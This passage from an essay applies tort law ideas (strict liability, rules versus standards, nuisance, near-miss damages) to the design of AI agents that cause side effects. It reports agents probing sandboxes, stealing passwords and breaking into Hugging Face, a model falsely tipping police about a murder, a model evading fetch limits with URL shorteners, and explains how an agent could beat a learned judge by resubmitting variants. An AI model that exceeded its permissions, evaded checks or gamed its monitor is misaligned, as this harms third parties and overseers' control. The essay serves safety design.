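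Suppose a user wants the table of museum prices updated several times a month. The first update is worth 12 to the user, and the next three are worth 9, 6 and 3. Without a speed limit, each update causes the museums 10 units of harm on average. A speed limit reduces the value of each update to the user by 1 and the average harm to 4, since a few old servers crash even at the slower speed. The limit is clearly worthwhile, and the user adopts it under either rule.

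| Update | Value to the user | User's gain under negligence | User's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | −2 |

Under negligence, the user orders all four updates. Subtracting the cost of care and the harm to museums from their value leaves 30 − 4 − 16 = 10. Under strict liability, the user stops at three, which leaves 27 − 3 − 12 = 12. An agent trained only to avoid careless visits would likewise make too many careful ones.

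A court could in theory call the fourth update negligent, but courts rarely examine how much of an activity someone does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was necessary or the car needed to be so large. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have built the system at all.

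Strict liability also has a drawback, as Shavell recognised, because full compensation gives potential victims less reason to limit their own exposure. A museum that is sure it would be compensated might leave its old server running for another year.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

A company's managers can respond to the threat of a lawsuit that nobody has yet brought, but reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy only in response to rewards and penalties that occur during training. If a disaster happens in one run in a million and training consists of 10,000 runs, the chance that training includes even one disaster is about 1%. Otherwise, the agent never receives the penalty, so its size makes no difference.

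Careless decisions are much more common than disasters. If the agent tests the limits of its sandbox in one run in a hundred, 10,000 runs offer about 100 chances to correct it. But penalising careless decisions works only if a person or program notices them at the time. During one OpenAI training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI identified the pattern only afterwards, when it reviewed its records with better monitoring.

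A designer could also charge the agent for the expected harm of each action:

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R - \lambda \sum_k p_k h_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of accident $k$, and $h_k$ is the harm it would do. With λ at 1, each careful update would carry a penalty of 4 whether or not a server crashed. The agent would receive this signal in every run and would still have Shavell's reason to stop at three updates. The weakness is the estimate of $p_k$, which should come from outside the agent because the agent might otherwise revise the risk downwards, as Mythos 5 did.

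Such estimates are least reliable for catastrophes. If a designer thinks an accident that would do a billion units of harm has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the penalty is 1. If the true chance is one in a million, the penalty should have been 1,000. After a small accident, the designer can correct the estimate and compensate the victim, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave no opportunity to do either. A hard limit is therefore safer than a penalty for actions that could cause one.

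### Harm too large to pay for

Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that companies pay for harm even if they followed best practice. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and even in a smaller disaster a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance. Once a possible accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, making the accident ten times worse doesn't increase the damages the company expects to pay.

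Weil therefore proposes punitive damages after near misses. If an AI system does moderate harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for both the harm and the uninsurable risk it took. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part. Patients who suffer side effects could sue, and the case would reveal that the system will deceive people to reach its goal.

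Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its AI will do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that costs $300 million a year and prevents the catastrophe and any near misses is worth taking. To charge the company for the whole risk, courts would make it pay, for each near miss, $1 trillion divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe.

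| When the company pays | Expected payments per year |
|---|---|
| After a catastrophe only | $10 million |
| Also after near misses, if there are 10 per catastrophe | $110 million |
| Also after near misses, if there are 1,000 per catastrophe | About $1 billion |

If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the company owes $1 billion for each near miss. It can pay that, and the precaution saves it money. If there are only ten, it should owe $100 billion for each, but it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy the precaution. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments may need to approve AI systems in advance if near misses turn out to be rare.

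Another difficulty with the proposal is that American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have not based awards on catastrophes that never happened. A company might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Courts could limit this by awarding the extra damages only when the precaution that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a large one.

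A court can also rule on liability only if someone sues. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", but TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead of a lawsuit. A private settlement like that may suit the victim, but its size won't necessarily reflect the risk to everyone else.

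### Power before harm

Rylands did nothing unlawful by filling his reservoir, and became liable only when the water reached the mine. To stop a danger earlier, a neighbour has to ask for an injunction against threatened harm and normally show that serious harm is likely. The suit against OpenAI seeks an order of this kind to prevent further hacking by the company's agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Foreseeability is no obstacle to an injunction, as Lord Goff noted in *Cambridge Water*, because the defendant knows what might happen by the time a court grants one.

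An impact penalty can apply sooner, when the reservoir is built. Because attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, an agent might lose reward for stealing administrator passwords even if it never used them. This would be useful because agents may gather power long before they do damage. Some of the agents in the July incident had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

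However, the penalty for such a theft may be small, because the theft is compared with waiting a single step. An agent that already knows how to steal the passwords could still steal them after waiting, so without discounting, the theft adds nothing to what it can achieve and the penalty is zero.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a step toward the passwords makes a goal that depends on them 1/0.9 times as valuable as waiting does. If every auxiliary goal depends on them, the penalty is about 0.11λ per step, or 1.1λ for a ten-step break-in. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 only by breaking in, a λ above about 0.9 would deter it. That leaves little room for error, because in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

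A direct rule against taking passwords or access that nobody has granted avoids this calculation. Unlike a penalty on every gain in ability, it also lets the agent accept new abilities from someone entitled to give them, such as a user who asks it to install a program.

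## Can "reasonable" be specified before the agent acts?

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle what is allowed before anyone acts, from standards, which leave most of that decision until the facts are known. A ban on taking passwords is a rule. An instruction not to burden a website unreasonably is a standard, because applying it requires looking at the server, the urgency of the task and the alternatives. Judges mostly apply standards after the event, but an agent has to decide what counts as "reasonable" just before it acts, and a popular agent may have to do so millions of times a day.

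### Deciding early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Either way, somebody has to work out how fast is too fast. Officials who set a limit do this once for all drivers, whereas under the standard each driver has to guess and each court that hears a case has to work it out again. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply.

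When thousands of people face much the same situation every year, working out the answer once in advance saves a great deal of repeated effort. If a situation may never arise, or never recurs in the same form, most of the effort of writing a rule for it is wasted. Kaplow also separated timing from complexity. A speed limit set in advance could vary with rain, traffic and the hour, and a court judging "reasonable speed" afterwards could apply the standard crudely. Rules tend to forbid too much or too little because working out the details in advance takes a lot of work.

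A simple formula for the total cost of each approach makes the trade-off clearer:

$$C_{\mathrm{rule}} = F_r + n(a_r + e_r), \qquad C_{\mathrm{standard}} = F_s + n(a_s + e_s)$$

Here $F$ is the cost of writing the instruction, $n$ is the number of decisions, $a$ is the cost of applying the instruction to each one, and $e$ is the average cost of mistakes per decision.

Suppose a company wants to limit how fast its agents read websites. Writing a rule costs $2,000, because engineers have to test different servers, and applying it costs nothing. Writing a standard costs $100, but a second language model has to judge each visit, at one cent per visit. If neither leads to mistakes, the rule is cheaper after $1,900/$0.01 = 190,000 visits. A company whose agents make a million visits a day would reach that number in under five hours.

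But servers differ, so a single speed limit will be too fast for some sites and needlessly slow for others. Suppose these mistakes cost an average of 2 cents per visit, while the second model's mistakes cost half a cent. Each visit then costs 2 cents under the rule and 1.5 cents under the standard, so the rule never becomes cheaper overall, however many visits there are. A high volume of decisions favours rules only if the decisions are sufficiently alike. Language models have also made standards cheaper to apply since 1992, because a judgment that once took an hour of a lawyer's time may now cost a cent, though they have not necessarily made standards more accurate.

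A standard can also turn into a set of rules. Once a court has decided that a certain speed is unreasonable on a certain kind of road, later drivers can rely on the decision. An AI company can create rules this way on purpose. If its agents take a million actions a day and it sends one in 10,000 to human reviewers, the reviewers have 100 cases a day to decide. Each decision can then serve as a rule for similar actions the next day.

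Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, found another advantage in starting with a standard. An authority can watch what people do, infer how costly compliance is for them and then set a better requirement, though people who guessed wrong have to adjust. Adjusting may be easy for software, since one changed setting can reach every agent. They also found, however, that participants who are large relative to the market will act strategically to influence the eventual standard, while such participants can't influence a rule this way. A company that runs a large share of the agents visiting museum websites would be in that position. If its agents all send ten requests a second before anyone has settled what is reasonable, the company can later argue that ten is normal and that slowing down would be expensive.

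### A scope and a standard

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) combines a rule about side effects with a standard. The rule requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data used), and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether that is right.

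The assistant must then keep strictly to the scope, even if going beyond it seems to benefit the user. It may ask for a wider scope but can't assume one. This resembles trespass to land, where Steenberg's delivery across the snowy field was wrong however little damage it did. The rule is also easy to apply. OpenAI suggests storing the scope in a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that software can check the assistant's actions against it.

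Within the scope, a standard applies. The assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action proportionate to the objective. It should prefer methods that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users", and that it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it might back up data or do a trial run. This standard is closer to nuisance, particularly the American balancing test, because the usefulness of the task affects how much disruption is acceptable.

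Suppose the employee who wants the table of museum prices agrees that the agent may read public web pages and save one new file by eight in the morning. The two parts of the Model Spec would then divide the work as follows:

| Possible side effect | Under the agreed scope | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a members' area | Forbidden | No judgment needed |
| Overwriting a colleague's file | Forbidden | No judgment needed |
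| Sending an enquiry through a contact form | Forbidden unless the employee widens the scope | If allowed, keep it short and send it once |
| Requesting pages rapidly | Allowed, because nobody mentioned speed | Slow down, because there are ten hours to spare |

The comparison with trespass weakens when the property belongs to someone else. A landowner decides who may cross the land, but the user and the assistant agree on the scope without the museum. An employee might happily approve a visit to another museum's members' area.

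OpenAI also requires explicit authorisation for hacking, and some instructions that no user can override are meant to stop models from breaking the law. But a non-user's everyday protection comes mainly from the standard, and one of its two guiding principles is to avoid unpleasant surprises for the *user*. A designer could strengthen the rule by adding another field to the record that lists whose systems the agent will enter and who gave permission.

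OpenAI also warns that asking too often may train users to approve everything automatically. The scope therefore has to be narrow enough to prevent surprises and wide enough that users still pay attention to requests for confirmation. In the SABENCH experiments, asking more often reduced unauthorised changes but left more tasks unfinished.

A good specification doesn't guarantee that models will behave well. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it. The October 2025 version told assistants to act as if side effects were real, even when they were probably in a simulation, unless instructed otherwise, but nine months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

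### A tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the instructions, which barred the model from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or submitting anything "destructive", but did not forbid it to send forms.

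On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It submitted the form without a name or contact details. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

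Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. This tip probably did have minimal impact, but mainly because of a spam filter.

The list of forbidden actions had an obvious gap. Adding "never submit a form" would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from using many search boxes and contact pages, and an agent whose job is to try out tasks on web pages needs some of them. A ban on police forms alone would not cover forms for hospitals, courts and child protection services.

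A list of permitted actions would fail more safely than a list of forbidden ones, because the agent would skip a harmless task missing from the first but might do something harmful missing from the second. So the incident is evidence against incomplete prohibitions, not against rules in general. OpenAI's Model Spec includes among its examples of side effects changing external documents through POST requests, which browsers commonly use to send completed forms. An agent following it would at least have had a reason to treat the submission as something that needed justifying.

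A standard would probably have done better, since hardly anyone would think it reasonable to send an invented sighting to murder investigators. Submitting the form also added almost no benefit, because the model could have practised filling it in and stopped before the final click. An instruction not to submit anything the recipient would reasonably object to covers the police, the hospital and the court without listing them.

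However, the original instructions already included something like a standard, because deciding what is "destructive" takes judgment. A false lead can waste investigators' time and raise a family's hopes. The model either did not take this into account or did not count it as destructive. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, a vaguer instruction might not have helped, because a model that overlooks the real person reading the form won't account for what that person would find reasonable.

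The better design combines a rule with a standard. The rule would make the agent pause before every submission, and the standard would determine whether it proceeds. A separate program could enforce the pause and require answers to three questions: who will receive the message, whether it is true, and whether the recipient would want it. An ordinary search would pass quickly, but the invented sighting would fail because it is false.

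That separate program matters because agents also get around rules. Another of Anthropic's categories is Claude using URL-shortening services to evade limits in the tool it uses to fetch pages. Fortune reports another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. These tools are useful, but blocking known cases is the easier half of the problem.

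### Filling gaps with law

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect gaps of this kind. They want researchers to build AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the law and customs around it, as the mover in their example does when she walks around the vase.

They also draw on a result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If an employer can measure only part of a job, paying heavily for that part leads workers to neglect the rest, so a weaker incentive may work better. Similarly, an agent rewarded heavily for completing a table of prices and for nothing else has a strong reason to ignore everyone else's convenience. Reducing the reward might prevent some side effects that nobody thought to penalise.

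John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes a broader case for borrowing from law. Legislators can't foresee every situation a statute will cover, and the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that may happen between them. Standards are one established way to handle this. A word such as "reasonable" has an advantage over a phrase that a designer has just invented, because courts have decided what it meant in many particular disputes and a language model can learn from those decisions.

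Nay also argues that law has a better claim to represent a society's values than the alternatives available to designers. He accepts that the law partly reflects who held power in the past. But citizens can take part in changing it, which they can't easily do with one company's list of values. This is particularly relevant to third parties such as the owner of the small museum, who has no contract with the AI company but can vote, sue and complain to a legislator.

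*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of using law. Designers can make AI systems comply with legal rules, such as a ban on unauthorised access to computers. They can adapt the methods lawyers use to interpret rules, for example by reading "destructive" in light of why somebody wrote it. They can also use legal concepts as a model for making systems reliable and cooperative. The comparison between agents and neighbours mostly belongs to this third use, because a website isn't land and an agent isn't a legal person. Designers can therefore borrow from nuisance law as a useful model, but they can't claim that the law requires it.

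### Predicting other people's judgments

An agent that uses a legal standard has to predict what a court or an ordinary person would say about an action it has not yet taken. Nay tested one version of this ability in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), using thousands of labelled examples built from American court opinions on fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that someone owes when managing another person's affairs. OpenAI's latest model at the time was 78% accurate, its predecessor was 73% accurate, and a model from 2020 was 27% accurate, which is worse than chance.

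Newer models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do now. But the figures concern loyalty to a client, who corresponds to the agent's user. A model could identify exactly what it owes the employee and still estimate poorly how much inconvenience the museum must accept.

Yonathan Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) comes closer to that question by comparing models with ordinary people. Arbel used randomised controlled trials in several legal contexts and collected more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Randomly varying the facts of a case shows which facts change people's judgments and whether the same facts change a model's. This is a more demanding test than comparing verdicts, because a model could reach the usual verdict for the wrong reasons. Some models reproduced patterns in people's decisions. In negligence cases, both people and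 models gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, although textbooks often explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

This is encouraging for a designer who wants an agent to anticipate objections, but public opinion can differ from what a court would decide. In case A, rapid requests cost the museum 30 to save the user 10, so they are unreasonable on a comparison of costs. If social cues include what everyone else does, a model that imitates public opinion might still classify the requests as acceptable because other bots are just as fast. Lord Goff refused to make that kind of allowance for tanneries that stored solvents. A designer therefore has to choose whether the agent should predict what the public would accept or what a court would decide.

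Public opinion is probably a better guide than measured harm for everyday courtesies, such as not phoning a stranger at midnight. The designer should rely more on measured harm for technical risks that most people have never encountered, such as a server that fails under forty requests a second. People's judgments about other people may not transfer to an agent that can repeat a minor annoyance thousands of times within hours.

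A model can also predict judgments well and then ignore them. Mythos 5 attacked systems even though it would recognise, if asked, that real people would suffer. Arbel's method tests a model's answers about a case, which are not enough to show how it will behave while pursuing a goal of its own.

A separate judge, perhaps another language model, could estimate the probability $q$ that a proposed action is unreasonable. Let $g$ be the gain from the action, $L$ the harm if it is unreasonable, and $a$ the cost of asking a human reviewer, who for simplicity is always right. Acting immediately is worth $g - qL$ on average. Asking first is worth $(1-q)g - a$, because the action goes ahead only if the reviewer approves. Asking is therefore better than acting when

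$$q > \frac{a}{L-g}$$

provided that $L$ is greater than $g$. Suppose the agent wants to send a museum an enquiry that would gain 1 and do 3 units of harm if unreasonable, and asking costs 0.5. The agent should ask if $q$ is above 0.5/2, or 25%. A message to murder investigators might also gain 1 but do 200 units of harm if it is misleading, so the threshold falls to 0.5/199, or about 0.25%. In either case, if $q$ is above 50%, asking isn't worth its cost either, and the agent should drop the idea.

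This gives "reasonable" a practical meaning before the agent acts, without requiring a complete definition. The judge can leave some difficult cases unsettled, but it has to identify them as difficult, and its probabilities have to be about right.

### Getting past the judge

An agent rewarded for satisfying a learned judge has an incentive to find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a hundred. An agent that submits one such plan has a 1% chance of approval. If it submits 300 versions of the plan, and the judge's mistakes on each version are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The agent may do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whichever versions pass.

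Fixed rules have the same weakness, as the URL shorteners show, and they are often less likely to catch a trick their designers didn't foresee. A designer can also make a judge harder to exploit. If the agent gets only three attempts, the chance of a mistaken approval falls to about 3%. The judge can check the record of what the agent did instead of the agent's description of it, and treat repeated rewriting as suspicious. The designer can keep a second judge out of training and use it to detect when the agent has learned to satisfy only the first.

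These measures are adequate for slow websites and unwanted emails, but not for break-ins, where a 3% failure rate would be alarming. A learned standard should therefore operate only inside fixed limits, just as the Model Spec's standard applies only within the agreed scope.

### Disputed cases and missing ones

Another objection is that court decisions contain no single correct answer for a model acting as judge to learn, because courts disagree. *Fearn* divided the UK Supreme Court three to two, and the three appeal judges in the falcon case reached three different conclusions. Courts in Florida and Wisconsin disagreed about whether blocking a neighbour's sunlight can be a nuisance.

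The model can still learn how much disagreement to expect, which is almost as useful to an agent. If it predicts that two judges in five would find an action unreasonable, $q$ is 40%, and in the museum enquiry example the agent should ask. Training the model to predict only the winning side would lose that information. When the law differs between places, an agent can often choose an action that is acceptable under both sets of rules. Slow visits to the museum's website would be acceptable on either English or American reasoning, and would cost the user 10 in case A. OpenAI gives similar advice for when a model is unsure what a user wants, recommending assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible possibilities.

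The missing cases are a greater difficulty. Nobody sues over the few minutes it takes to answer an agent's enquiry, some poor or busy people never bring their claims, and many serious disputes end in private settlements. Reported cases therefore underrepresent these harms, including the small annoyances that agents cause most often. A model could wrongly classify anything that has never led to a judgment as acceptable.

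Designers can fill part of this gap with complaints, websites' published limits for bots, and surveys of the people who receive agents' messages. Surveys are especially valuable because they reach people who would never sue or complain. Designers could also apply Arbel's experimental approach to new cases, such as 300 museums that each receive an automated enquiry. They could do this before releasing the agent, and it would cost far less than litigation.

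### Lawful and still harmful

Even an agent that predicted every court ruling correctly could cause serious harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents may do great social harm while obeying the law. *Bradford v Pickles* is an old example, since Pickles was entitled to divert water that a town needed.

Agents could make such harm much more common, because some behaviour is legal partly because few people are expected to bother with it. Suppose a town's restaurants have 210 tables on a Saturday evening. Seventy users each ask an agent to keep their options open, and each agent books three tables, then cancels two at the last minute. Even if every booking is lawful, the agents have taken all the tables, and 140 may stand empty while other people eat at home. A legislature could forbid the practice, but probably only after the harm had occurred many times.

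This is a good reason not to treat legality as sufficient. Legal standards are still useful, because an agent that respects other people's property and avoids unreasonable harm is much safer than one that doesn't. A designer can add a smaller penalty for lawful losses, like the second term in the penalty based on entitlements, to give each agent a reason to release its spare tables early. The designer can also judge the bookings by their combined effect, as Mr Justice Chitty judged the two organs.

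Designers who encourage agents to correct the law's failings risk the opposite danger. An agent may treat preventing a great social harm as justification for breaking into a system or deceiving someone. The Model Spec forbids assistants to act as enforcers of law or morality, or to act to benefit humanity unless instructed to. The same limit makes sense here. An agent's concern about lawful harm should be a reason to do less or to ask first. Out of that concern, it may give up two of its own three tables, but it should never cancel a stranger's booking.
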